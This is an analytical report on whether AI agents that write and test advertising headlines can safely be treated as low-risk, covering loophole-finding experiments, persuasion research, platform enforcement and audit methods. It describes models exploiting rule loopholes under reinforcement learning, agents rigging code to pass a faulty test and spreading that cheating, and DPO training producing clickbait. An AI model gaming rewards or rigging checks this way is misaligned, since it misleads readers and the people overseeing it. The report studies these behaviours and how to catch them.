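Defeating a rule's purpose doesn't always harm anyone much, which is a more serious problem for the case against the tier. Many people would side with the traveller who gets off early. Gemini also rated how severe the harm would be if someone carried out each strategy, and the trained model's historical strategies averaged 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 4. SocioHack shows that a score-seeking model readily finds strategies that the rules failed to exclude, but it doesn't establish how many of them are harmful, so it doesn't refute the second premise.

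### Views minus penalties

The SocioHack environment closest to a persuasion loop is about social media engagement. An agent earns one point per 1,000 views and 20 points for content that reaches its audience. It loses 10 points if the platform removes the content and 100 if the platform suspends the account. The score doesn't depend on whether the posts are true or whether anyone was glad to have seen them.

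The penalties are also small compared with what a popular post earns. An agent earns 100 points from 100,000 views on a post but loses only 10 if the post is removed.

Repeated prompting reached a maximum score of 720 in this environment, and reinforcement learning reached about 25 times that, or roughly 18,000. If nearly all the points came from views, that would be about 18 million views. Views on real platforms don't follow a simulator's fixed rules, so the number is weak evidence of what an agent could achieve there. The 25-fold gap is also far larger than the typical advantage of reinforcement learning, which raised recall on the historical rules by 8 to 18 percentage points.

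### Penalties, patches and self-critique

The team tested whether higher penalties would reduce loopholes by multiplying every penalty by factors from 0 to 20. At the top setting, the penalty for a suspended account would be 2,000 points instead of 100. Higher penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but recall stayed roughly flat, and even at the top setting the model recovered most of the historical loopholes. This makes sense if the model's strategies avoid triggering the penalties, because the size of a penalty then has no effect.

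However, the design of the reward may exaggerate this result. The reward depends on how a plan ranks and whether it sets a record, so a larger penalty changes the reward only if it changes one of those. In a loop that maximised the score itself, a 2,000-point loss might matter more.

Changes to the training process didn't help much either. Recall averaged 70% on three of the historical rule systems. Making the model's output less random lowered it the most, to 57%. A KL penalty, which AdLlama's training also used to keep the model close to its starting point, left recall between 67% and 73%.

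Patching worked slowly. When the team extended training to 100 rounds on five rule systems, the model kept finding new loopholes. Some of its later plans followed the wording of the patches but used the same trick, because many patches banned only a visible feature of a plan. Yet in four of the five systems, no plan passed in the final round, by which time the rules had gained between 12 and 58 patches. Enough patches may eventually close a rule system's loopholes, but advertisers and regulators can rarely add a rule after every trick.

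When the team asked the model to critique its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. It was good at spotting them when a strategy contained explicit legal or ethical language, but bad at it when the loophole depended on an ambiguous procedure or on how two institutions interacted. The model often refused when a prompt explicitly told it to hack the system, but hardly ever when the prompt asked for a high score, so the curtain seller's request for clicks would be unlikely to trigger a refusal.

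### From simulated rules to advertising law

Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measurement of economic damage. The simulator and its list of actions simplify how people exploit real institutions. The study also uses a model to judge whether a strategy matches an amendment. Its judgments matched the human labels on 93 of 100 pairs, although the two people who labelled the pairs agreed with each other on only 83. Known amendments cover only the loopholes that regulators have already noticed, so comparing strategies against them can miss other loopholes.

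The team tested four other open models, which found 46% to 52% of the historical loopholes. It did not test closed frontier models, which may be better at finding loopholes but also less likely to use them. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, but training a model not to cheat might not stop it from using a lawful loophole. *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes a benchmark by Sadler and Sherburn that measures how well frontier models find new legal vulnerabilities. The benchmark covers only flaws that could cause significant harm to society before anyone can fix them, which excludes a loophole in curtain advertising.

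SocioHack also has no judge who can consider what its rules are for. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, quotes researchers who used language models to find many apparently unrecorded vulnerabilities in German law. They acknowledge that courts deal with most exploits through interpretation, but worry that cheap legal reasoning could produce more exploits than courts can handle. Consumer law relies on interpretation more than most law does, because its test is whether a claim is likely to mislead people, which is much harder to get around than a numerical threshold. This is probably the best reason to expect fewer loopholes in advertising than in SocioHack. But a court can interpret the law only when someone brings a case, and hardly anyone would bring one over a headline that wasted 20 seconds of their time.

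### Agents that refuse to break the law

Some legal scholars think obeying the law is a good goal for AI agents. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose that agents should serve the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would do the people they work for more harm than good.

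The difference between a henchman and a law-following agent matters in advertising. Suppose a false headline would bring in $60 of extra profit and carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $50,000 penalty. The expected penalty is $5, so a henchman would publish the headline, but a law-following agent would not. A company that defines "no legal risk" as a low expected penalty is in effect telling its agent to act like a henchman.

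The proposal has a precedent in the law that governs people who act for others. O'Keefe and colleagues, quoted in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), argue that this law developed on the assumption that human agents have their own duty to obey the law. Without that duty, principals could profit from harm that their agents did to outsiders. An employee who writes advertisements can refuse to invent a medical claim, and the proposal would have software refuse too.

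Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises why law might be a better constraint than ethics. Democratically enacted laws are more legitimate than a developer's moral principles. They also come from a small set of authoritative sources, tend to be more precise, and have established procedures for settling disputes about them. These are real advantages for an advertiser.

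However, the proposal is narrower than a no-legal-risk tier. O'Keefe and colleagues make their case mainly for high-stakes settings such as government, and for core parts of constitutional, criminal and tort law. They are unsure when such a requirement would be justified elsewhere. They also don't argue that all lawful actions are safe, and according to Lawfare's summary, the law is not a complete guide to moral behaviour.

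The table applies the idea to a persuasion loop, assuming that the agent's duties include consumer law.

| What the loop might do | Would a law-following agent refuse? |
|---|---|
| Claim that doctors have confirmed a cure for insomnia | Yes |
| Invent customer reviews | Yes |
| Shorten a true finding to "asleep in minutes" | Only if it checks the claim against the trial |
| Leave the curtains out of the headline to make people curious | Probably not |
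| Show bad sleepers whichever lawful headline they are most likely to overrate | Only if the targeting breaks data protection law |
| Spend $300 on bored readers who never buy anything | No |

An agent that reliably refused the first two would prevent some of the worst outcomes. The self-critique result gives some hope of this, since the model was best at recognising exploits that contained explicit legal or ethical language. The agent could still use headlines that the law doesn't clearly prohibit, or that the agent lacks the facts to recognise as illegal.

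*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* discusses how AI systems could follow the spirit of the law as well as its letter. In advertising, following the spirit would roughly mean leaving readers able to make an informed choice. An agent that did this would reject many more misleading headlines. But it would have to judge what readers understood, and the low-risk tier was attractive because it seemed to make such judgments unnecessary.

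### A true headline that misleads

Suppose the comparison group in the curtain trial took an average of 30 minutes to fall asleep and the group with curtains took 21. A headline could then read "Blackout curtains cut the time it takes to fall asleep by 30%, trial finds". The figure is correct, the trial supports it, and the article gives the nine-minute difference. A lawyer would probably approve the headline, because any objection would depend on what readers infer from it.

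Some readers would probably misunderstand the headline. A person who lies awake for an hour each night might take 30% of that hour and expect to save 18 minutes, twice the average effect in the trial. That person is also more likely than most to click and to buy. If the headline with the percentage gets more clicks than one with the nine minutes, the loop will keep it. Higher fines won't change that, because the headline is unlikely to attract a fine. A law-following agent would also have no clear reason to refuse it.

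If the owner noticed the problem, they might add a rule that headlines must give times instead of percentages. The loop could then write "Adults with blackout curtains spent an hour less lying awake each week". Nine minutes a night comes to 63 minutes a week, so this headline is also true but still makes the effect look larger than it is. The trick is to pick whichever unit makes the effect look biggest, and the owner's rule, like many of SocioHack's patches, bans only one version of it. A rule that headlines must give the result in minutes per night would block both versions, but the owner would have to read enough headlines to notice the pattern.

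## What is the best case for treating these loops as low-risk?

Someone who favours low-risk status could accept that a loop will sometimes write a true but misleading headline, or even a false one, and still object to reviewing every headline. The curtain seller would have to get up eight times in a night to approve every round. That is worth doing only if the headlines cause real harm, and there are decent reasons to think they mostly don't. One advertisement barely affects anyone, customers leave sellers who mislead them, platforms remove bad ads, and companies have tested messages on the public for decades.

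### How much one message does

Large field experiments support the claim that ads have small effects. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited about 63,000 users and replaced all political ads in the feeds of a random subset with other ads for the last six weeks before the 2020 US election. The average Facebook user in the comparison group saw political ads 132 times in that period. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on what people knew, whether they voted or how they felt about the candidates. For favourability towards Donald Trump, the results rule out an effect larger than 0.024 standard deviations (SD).

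Covert persuasion by chatbot had about as little effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument, a limit that also applies to advertisements.

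Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that the impressive results from studies haven't led to any real-world persuasion.

These findings are about politics, though, where people hold firm views and constantly hear them challenged. Most presidential ads in the 2020 study went to the party's own supporters, and nearly half asked for donations. Few people have firm views about products like blackout curtains, and a headline only has to get a click. StubHub got customers to spend more by hiding its fees, without changing their opinions.

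An average can also hide harm to the people an advertiser targets. In *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) recorded the ads that about 13,500 Americans saw before the 2016 election and matched many of these people to official voting records. Ads discouraging people from voting went disproportionately to non-white voters in battleground counties where minorities were the majority. After weighting on 35 characteristics, people who saw such ads were 1.86% less likely to vote. The gap is small, and because this wasn't an experiment, an unmeasured difference between the groups may explain it. But a small average effect is weak evidence of safety if a loop learns to single out the most gullible 2% of its audience.

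### Conversations and headlines

The most alarming evidence on AI persuasion comes from conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people argued about UK policies with members of the public. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

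The team then looked for the source of the models' advantage. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply in about 90 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the team made a model write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over debaters who had extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

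A headline has about 15 words and room for perhaps one claim, so a loop that writes headlines can't use this advantage. The study is weak evidence against giving the curtain seller's agent low-risk status, and may support it. Longer one-way messages fall between headlines and conversations. In the earlier *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations were 41% more persuasive than a single written message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. Those figures imply that the written message alone moved opinions by about 7 points, among people paid to take part.

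A model can also beat ordinary advertising without being very persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that frontier models outperformed standard campaign ads in survey experiments with 19,145 people. But earlier research cited in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) put the average effect of campaign ads on vote choice at 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

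However, a loop may not be limited to headlines. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that US campaigns are experimenting with AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. If the curtain seller let the agent answer questions from people who had clicked, most of the reassurance above would no longer apply.

Persuasion also fades. Five to ten months after the conversations in the 2026 study, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That matters a great deal for an election, but a seller needs a belief to last only until the sale. In another of the team's experiments, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, while professional canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence. When people could donate again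 four and a half months later, the team detected no effect from either the model or the canvassers, but the first donations had already been made.

Advertisers buy ads because small effects add up. A Cato Institute research brief on the 2020 election study estimates that an extra $1,000 of spending brought a party at most 30 net votes and $2,208 in contributions, but notes that the ads may still have been worth their low price. Small harms can add up in the same way.

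### Refunds, complaints and lost trust

Customers punish some lies. If a headline promises that the curtains block all light and they don't, the buyer finds out on the first night, sends them back and perhaps leaves a bad review. The seller pays for the return and loses a repeat customer. Even a selfish seller therefore has good reason to avoid such headlines, whether or not a regulator is watching.

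This works less well for exaggerated benefits. A buyer who expected to fall asleep 18 minutes sooner but fell asleep nine minutes sooner probably won't notice the difference, because sleep varies so much from night to night, and so will have no reason to ask for a refund. People also don't reliably sense when someone is misleading them. In the 2026 persuasion study, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

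The table gives rough timings for the curtain seller, which are guesses except in the last row.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Seconds | Whether the headline misled anyone |
| Purchase | Minutes to days | Whether the buyer regrets it |
| Return or complaint | One to six weeks | Everyone who didn't buy, and buyers who can't tell |
| Fewer repeat customers | Months | Which headline was to blame |
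| Enforcement | Almost five years for Credit Karma | Most small advertisers |

The overnight agent finishes before the first parcel ships, so refunds can't influence what it writes in round six, though they may influence what the owner does next month.

Even if the owner ran the loop every night for months and fed returns into the score, the data would reveal very little about which headlines raise returns. One night's 80,000 impressions produce about 1,600 clicks, and if one visitor in 50 buys, there are 32 sales to divide among 80 headlines. By the sample-size formula for A/B tests, detecting that a headline doubles the return rate from 10% to 20% takes about 200 sales, or roughly 490,000 impressions of that headline, and the agent gives each headline 1,000 a night. It could pool similar headlines, such as those that state the benefit as a percentage, but somebody would first have to suspect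 that percentages were raising returns.

Complaints can arrive sooner than returns, but they help only if they reach someone who can change the ads. Credit Karma's support staff regularly heard complaints, but the company kept making its "pre-approved" claim for about three years.

A seller also bears only part of the harm from lost trust. Someone fooled by one curtain advertisement may ignore the next, whoever placed it, so honest competitors can lose sales too.

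### What platforms let through

The curtain seller's ads must follow Meta's advertising rules, and Meta can ban an advertiser who breaks them. A supporter could reasonably say that a loop running on a platform is always under some supervision.

How well this works is in serious doubt. *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (Horwitz, Reuters, 2025) describes internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta also estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam ads a day. According to PPC Land's account of the documents, Meta banned advertisers only when it was at least 95% certain that they were fraudulent, and charged other suspected fraudsters higher prices.

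The system that chose who saw the ads may have increased the harm. Ars Technica's *Bombshell report exposes how Meta relied on scam ad profits* (2025) reported that Meta's platforms targeted scam ads at the users most likely to click on them. A contextual bandit targets every ad this way, so this can happen without anyone intending harm.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams", The American Bazaar reported.

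Legal pressure has grown since then. In October 2026 Rhode Island sued Meta, alleging that the company had profited from scam ads and helped create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). On December 3 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) refers to millions of deceptive ads and billions of impressions in the EU. The Commission accuses Meta of failing to detect fake accounts that posted scam ads in bulk, often automatically, and of giving users inadequate tools to report such ads. Those tools are one of the ways complaints are supposed to discipline advertisers. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to an Associated Press report relayed by Bot Mutiny in *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop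 Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The curtain company has a name, an address and something to lose, unlike a criminal gang with disposable accounts, so judging it by Meta's record with fraudsters overstates the danger. But that record also shows that an honest company's reviewers can expect little help from the platform. Meta tolerated advertisers it thought were probably fraudulent, so it is unlikely to compare "Blackout curtains: asleep in minutes" with the results of a sleep trial.

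The higher prices matter because a loop receives price data immediately. If a misleading message gets 20% more clicks than an honest one, a surcharge of more than 20% would make each of its clicks cost more. An agent that maximised clicks per dollar would then drop the message without anyone having to explain why. But this would only work if the platform applied the surcharge to individual misleading headlines, and Meta applied its surcharge to advertisers it suspected of fraud.

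### Decades of A/B tests

Companies were testing messages on the public long before language models existed, mostly without scandal. Even clickbait doesn't reliably win in these tests. Anyone who expects an agent's tests to be much worse has to explain how they differ.

In most of those earlier tests, including Upworthy's and the *Washington Post*'s, a person had read every option and could have objected, though Credit Karma showed that this didn't guarantee honesty. This history therefore supports treating a loop as low-risk if it only chooses among messages a person has approved, provided it doesn't learn to show the worst of them to the people they suit least. It offers little evidence about loops that write their own messages.

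Market discipline has worked for human testing partly because people test slowly. A marketer who tests four headlines a week takes 20 weeks to test as many as the agent publishes in a night. In that time, customers return curtains and complain, and a colleague may ask where the insomnia claim came from.

Suppose each new headline has a 1% chance of misrepresenting the product. The chance that at least one headline does so is about 4% in a round of four and 55% in a night of 80. The marketer would face the same chance over 20 weeks, but would read each headline before anyone else did.

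### Small rates and large numbers

Small effects matter mainly because these systems can produce so many messages. In El and Zou's experiments, text feedback from simulated customers raised the share of Qwen's sales pitches that misrepresented the product from 0.91% to 1.27%, or 360 more misleading pitches per 100,000. If 10,000 advertisers each published 80 headlines a night, the same increase would add 2,880 misleading headlines a night.

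The 0.36-point increase comes from about four extra pitches, so the true increase could be close to zero or several times larger. The untrained model would also have written 910 misleading messages in every 100,000. Human copywriters misrepresent products too, and El and Zou didn't compare the models with them. If people do it more than 1.27% of the time, giving the work to a loop could reduce the total number of misleading messages.

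Choosing drafts by clicks may add more misrepresentation than the training did. If 0.91% of all drafts are misleading and misleading headlines get 20% more clicks than honest ones, about 2.3% of the winners in four-headline tests like Upworthy's will be misleading. That increase is roughly four times the one from training. If misleading headlines get only 2.3% more clicks, which is the effect of one negative word at Upworthy, about 1.1% of the winners will be misleading, hardly more than among the drafts. The case for low-risk status depends heavily on this click advantage, which nobody has measured in real advertising for claims verified as false.

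For a product like curtains, even the larger numbers don't add up to much money. At 1,000 impressions each, 360 misleading headlines would bring about 7,200 clicks and 144 sales. If every one of those buyers paid $60 for something worthless to them, they would lose $8,640, compared with about $375,000 of ad spending across all 100,000 headlines. This leaves out people who believed a headline without clicking, but it is still a strong argument for low-risk status. The same 144 sales could do much more serious harm if the product were a sleep supplement and some buyers put off seeing a doctor about sleep apnoea.

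These sums also assume that each loop goes wrong independently. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives reason to doubt this assumption when agents can see one another's work. Across 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid mostly gave them programming problems with a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and agents could pass only by rigging their code, which the instructions forbade.

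Agents working alone rarely cheated. Among agents who saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

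None of the tasks involved persuasion, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The habit didn't always last either, and most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes.

Even so, telling a lone agent that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised cheating from 4 cases in 68 to 30 in 68. The curtain seller's agent is in a similar position, since it is told that clicks are what count and its record lists past headlines with their scores. A false headline with a high click-through rate might encourage more false headlines, much as the promise of acceptance encouraged cheating. An agency that ran loops for 10,000 advertisers and let them all learn from the same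 list of winning ads could spread one seller's invented doctors to thousands of others overnight.

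## Which checks would catch a loop that has turned deceptive?

The most direct check on the curtain seller's agent is to read what it publishes. A reviewer who compares the headlines with the article can catch invented doctors, a missing "nine" and perhaps a percentage that makes a small effect look large, but this takes time.

### Spot checks

Suppose a share r of an agent's messages misrepresent the product, and a reviewer reads n of them at random. The chance of seeing no bad message is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer needs

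n ≥ log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − r)

After training with text feedback, 1.27% of Qwen's sales pitches in El and Zou's experiments misrepresented the product. At that rate, a reviewer would need to read 235 randomly chosen pitches to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misrepresentation, compared with 328 at the untrained model's rate of 0.91%. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) uses the same formula and mentions a shortcut called the rule of three. Under this rule, a reviewer who reads n messages and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n.

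One bad message doesn't show that the loop is getting worse. Distinguishing a rate of 1.27% from one of 0.91% takes about 13,000 messages per group, according to the sample-size formula for A/B tests. The curtain seller's agent would need more than five months to write that many.

The curtain seller doesn't need to sample, because checking all 80 headlines at 30 seconds each takes 40 minutes. An agency running 10,000 such loops can't read 800,000 headlines a night. If its reviewers sampled 299 and found nothing wrong, they could be confident that fewer than 1% were misleading, but that could still be almost 8,000 headlines.

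Reviewers should also take account of how many people saw each message. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest does this every day. Its measure of prevalence is

prevalence = impressions of violating content ÷ all impressions

Suppose one of a bandit's 80 headlines is false and has received a fifth of all impressions. A reviewer who picks ten headlines at random has a 12.5% chance of including the false one. If each pick is weighted by impressions, the chance is 89%. Pinterest also samples more heavily from content that a model scores as risky, then corrects for this in its estimate.

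Longer texts are harder to audit. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) simulates reviewers who check a fixed number of claims in texts of different lengths. If a sales page makes ten claims and one is false, a reviewer who checks three at random misses the false one 70% of the time. If the page makes 80 claims, the reviewer misses it 96% of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more claims were more persuasive, so a loop that optimises for persuasion might pad its texts with claims and, as a side effect, make them harder to audit.

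A reviewer who has read the article may also be a poor judge of what a stranger would infer from the headline alone.

### Letting a model do the reading

A language model can read every headline before publication, but its mistakes matter a great deal when violations are rare. If t is the true rate of misleading messages, s the share of them that the model catches and f the share of honest messages that it wrongly flags, then

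measured rate = s × t + f × (1 − t)

With t at 1.27%, s at 90% and f at 1%, the model flags 2.13% of messages, and almost half of the flagged messages are honest. An operator who knows s and f can recover the true rate:

t = (measured rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

But if f rose from 1.0% to 1.4%, perhaps because the agent had started writing in a new style, the measured rate would rise by 0.4 points, more than the increase in misrepresentation that El and Zou found in Qwen's pitches. Dobi and colleagues therefore keep checking the model's labels against human judgments. They report that model labelling cut costs by more than 90% with decisions of comparable quality.

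Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that reading only the flagged messages can't put any useful limit on what the filter missed. Suppose a filter flags five of the 80 headlines and passes 75. The owner could read all five without learning how many of the other 75 are false. If only one of those 75 were false, the owner would have to read 72 of them to be 95% sure of finding it. Reading 34 and finding none false would be enough to rule out five or more with the same confidence.

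ASA's *Active Ad Monitoring system* describes how the UK's advertising regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), uses AI models to flag ads that may break the rules, while human experts decide whether to act. Marketing Beat's *How the ASA used AI to monitor 28 million online ads* (2025) reports that this system identified 94% of the 33,903 ads that were amended or withdrawn in 2024. According to ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*, the regulator scanned nearly 60 million ads in 2025 and resolved complaints about 25,397. Scanning evidently finds many ads that the regulator wouldn't have acted on from complaints alone. The figures don't show how many misleading ads the models failed to flag.

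### A cap on misled readers

An operator can also change what the loop tries to achieve. Instead of maximising clicks alone, the loop could maximise them subject to a cap on the share of people it misleads:

maximise Σ xᵢpᵢ, subject to Σ xᵢmᵢ ≤ c

Here xᵢ is message i's share of impressions, pᵢ is its CTR, mᵢ is the share of people who come away from it with a false belief, and c is the cap.

Suppose the honest message, with a CTR of 3.0%, misleads 2% of the people who see it, and the misleading one, with a CTR of 3.6%, misleads 20%. If the 5% cap applies to the average across both messages, the loop gets the most clicks by showing the misleading message to one person in six, which brings the average exactly to the cap. A contextual bandit would choose people who sleep badly, since they click more on the misleading message. Applying the cap to each message separately would prevent this, because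 the misleading message could then never run. The cap should also hold within each group of readers that the system can target, in case a message misleads few people overall but many of those who sleep badly.

Advertising researchers already use constrained objectives, though usually to limit other things. *RELATE* (2026) treats the writing of ads as a constrained optimization problem. *Multi-task Offline Reinforcement Learning for Online Advertising in Recommender Systems* (2025) limits the total cost of showing ads, then simplifies the problem by subtracting a penalty from the reward. For the curtain seller, the penalised score of a message would be

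score = pᵢ − λmᵢ

where λ is the number of clicks that one misled reader cancels out. The honest message wins if λ is more than about 0.033, or one click for every 30 misled readers. Even an owner who cared very little about misleading people would choose it, provided the loop had a good estimate of m.

That estimate is hard to get because somebody has to ask people who saw the headline, including those who didn't click, what they think the trial found. By the spot-check formula, showing that a headline misleads fewer than 5% of people takes at least 59 answers, even if every answer is correct. If one person in 100 answers, getting 59 answers takes 5,900 impressions, but the agent gives each headline only 1,000. The agent could survey only the readers of its strongest headlines and delay releasing those headlines more widely until the answers arrived, but this would be much slower than the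 overnight loop. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. And the cap covers only the false beliefs that the survey asks about, much as SocioHack's penalties had little effect on strategies that didn't trigger them.

Simulated readers would be faster and cheaper, but they may be poor predictors of what real readers click. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) tested models on 2,892 pairs of Upworthy headlines with clearly different click-through rates. When asked which headline it would click on, a model with 8 billion parameters picked the one with the higher rate 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. It tended to favour headlines phrased as questions, which got fewer clicks from real readers. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 72.1% of the time. After training on real click data, the small model reached 86.5%.

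Those tests measured how well models predict readers' clicks, not their beliefs. But if an untrained model is this poor at predicting whether people will click a headline, an operator shouldn't assume it can predict what they will infer from that headline. A model trained on real survey answers might do better, and building one would require collecting many answers first.

### Outcomes that arrive later

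An operator can add refunds, complaints, unsubscribes and satisfaction ratings to the score. All of these come from real people, but each misses some kinds of harm. Refunds and complaints mostly miss people who believed a headline but bought nothing. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that user reports were only weakly correlated with how much violating content people saw. People quickly unsubscribe from annoying emails, but a reader who believes an exciting false claim has little reason to. Satisfaction ratings can detect regret, but people who don't know they were misled may give high marks, and users gave the flattering version of GPT-4o a thumbs up.

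All four are better than clicks alone, provided the operator keeps the refund page and the unsubscribe link out of the agent's reach.

Some effects take months to appear. Google studied whether people who see poor search ads gradually stop clicking on ads at all. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a simple way to separate this change in people from the immediate effect of the ads in front of them. Two groups see different ads for about three months, and then both see the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they saw earlier.

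A second design gives results sooner. Google showed the new ads to one fixed group throughout the study. Each day, it also showed them to a new random group who had mostly seen the old ads. Since both groups saw the same ads that day, the difference between them showed how much the fixed group had changed.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that people clicked less after seeing poor ads and more after seeing good ones. The effect depended on how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they linked to were. In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to user satisfaction after a click, and it later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Short-term tests might have supported showing more ads.

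This is good evidence that a company can measure delayed harm and profit from reducing it. But Google shows people ads year after year, so it bears more of the cost when they stop clicking than the curtain seller would. The measure can also be misleading, because a frightening headline would count as a success if it made people click more on later headlines.

Later experiments on the number of ads had mixed results. Huang and colleagues (2018) varied the number of audio ads on the music service Pandora over 21 months and found that people who heard more ads listened less. But Sahni and Zhang (2024) found that users of a search engine were more satisfied with it when they saw more ads. Neither result shows what happens when ads become less truthful, but together they suggest that an operator has to measure long-run effects on its own audience.

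### Holdout groups

A/B tests usually judge one change at a time. A holdout group is a random set of people who don't get any of the changes. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests a day and keep a holdout group to measure the combined effect of the changes over time. Collis used Facebook's holdout group for a study covering nine years.

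The curtain seller could keep a random tenth of the audience on headlines that a person had approved, and compare that group's returns, complaints and survey answers with everyone else's. This would help catch edits that each look harmless, such as the steps from "nine minutes sooner" to "asleep in minutes". It also needs much less data than testing each headline separately, because it compares the whole loop with the approved headlines.

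At 32 sales a night, a seller would need about 27 nights of sales, plus a few weeks for the returns to arrive, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the loop had doubled the return rate from 10% to 20%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% would take almost seven years. A small seller can therefore use a holdout group to detect serious harm from its loop, but only a large operator could detect subtle harm this way.

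### Restricting what the agent can say

All of these checks look for deception after the agent has produced it. An operator can also limit what the agent can publish.

The strictest version lets the agent choose only from messages a person has approved. This reliably keeps out claims that the reviewer would recognise as false. It misses errors the reviewer shares, and it doesn't stop the agent from matching the most flattering approved message to the people most likely to overrate the product. The seller also loses most of the benefit of having an agent write.

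A looser version is a list of approved claims. The curtain company might approve "adults in a trial fell asleep nine minutes sooner, on average" and file the trial with it. The agent could write any opening, but its factual claims would have to come from the list. *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (2025) presents Claim Advisor, a tool that uses language models to help companies create claims with scientific support. With an approved list, the company gathers its evidence before publishing a claim, as the FTC requires.

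A person or a program then has to check that a headline stays within the list. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) describes an online shop's system for writing ads from current product data and checking them with fixed rules and a language model. The paper reports fewer errors and lower costs for human checking. Such a system should be good at catching a wrong price or a material that the product description doesn't mention, like the silicone watch case in El and Zou's experiments.

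The operator could also require the agent to attach an exact sentence from the article to every claim. Ordinary software can check whether the sentence appears in the article, and a person or a model can then judge whether it supports the headline. The article has no sentence about doctors or a cure, so the agent would have nothing to attach to those claims in the insomnia headline. For "asleep in minutes", it could attach the sentence about nine minutes, and the reviewer would see at once that the two don't match.

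Current models are only moderately good at backing up claims with exact quotes. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models could do this when answering clinical questions, and the best model gave quotes that fully supported about 75% of its claims. The task should be easier with a curtain article, which is much shorter than the medical literature, but an operator who strictly required such quotes might still have to discard some honest headlines.

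"Blackout curtains cut the time it takes to fall asleep by 30%" would pass all of these tests if the article gave the times for both groups. The headline that doesn't mention the curtains would also pass. The minutes-per-night rule would exclude the 30% claim, but to catch the other headline, the operator would need a rule about what a headline must include or a survey of what readers infer.

### Teaching a model why headlines win

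Researchers have also tried to change what models learn from headline tests. The usual approach is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the winner more likely and the loser less likely, while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. When DPO was applied to headline tests, it produced a clear case of reward hacking. *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%. In *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, a presentation on the same research, Sudhir (2026) says that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times more common.

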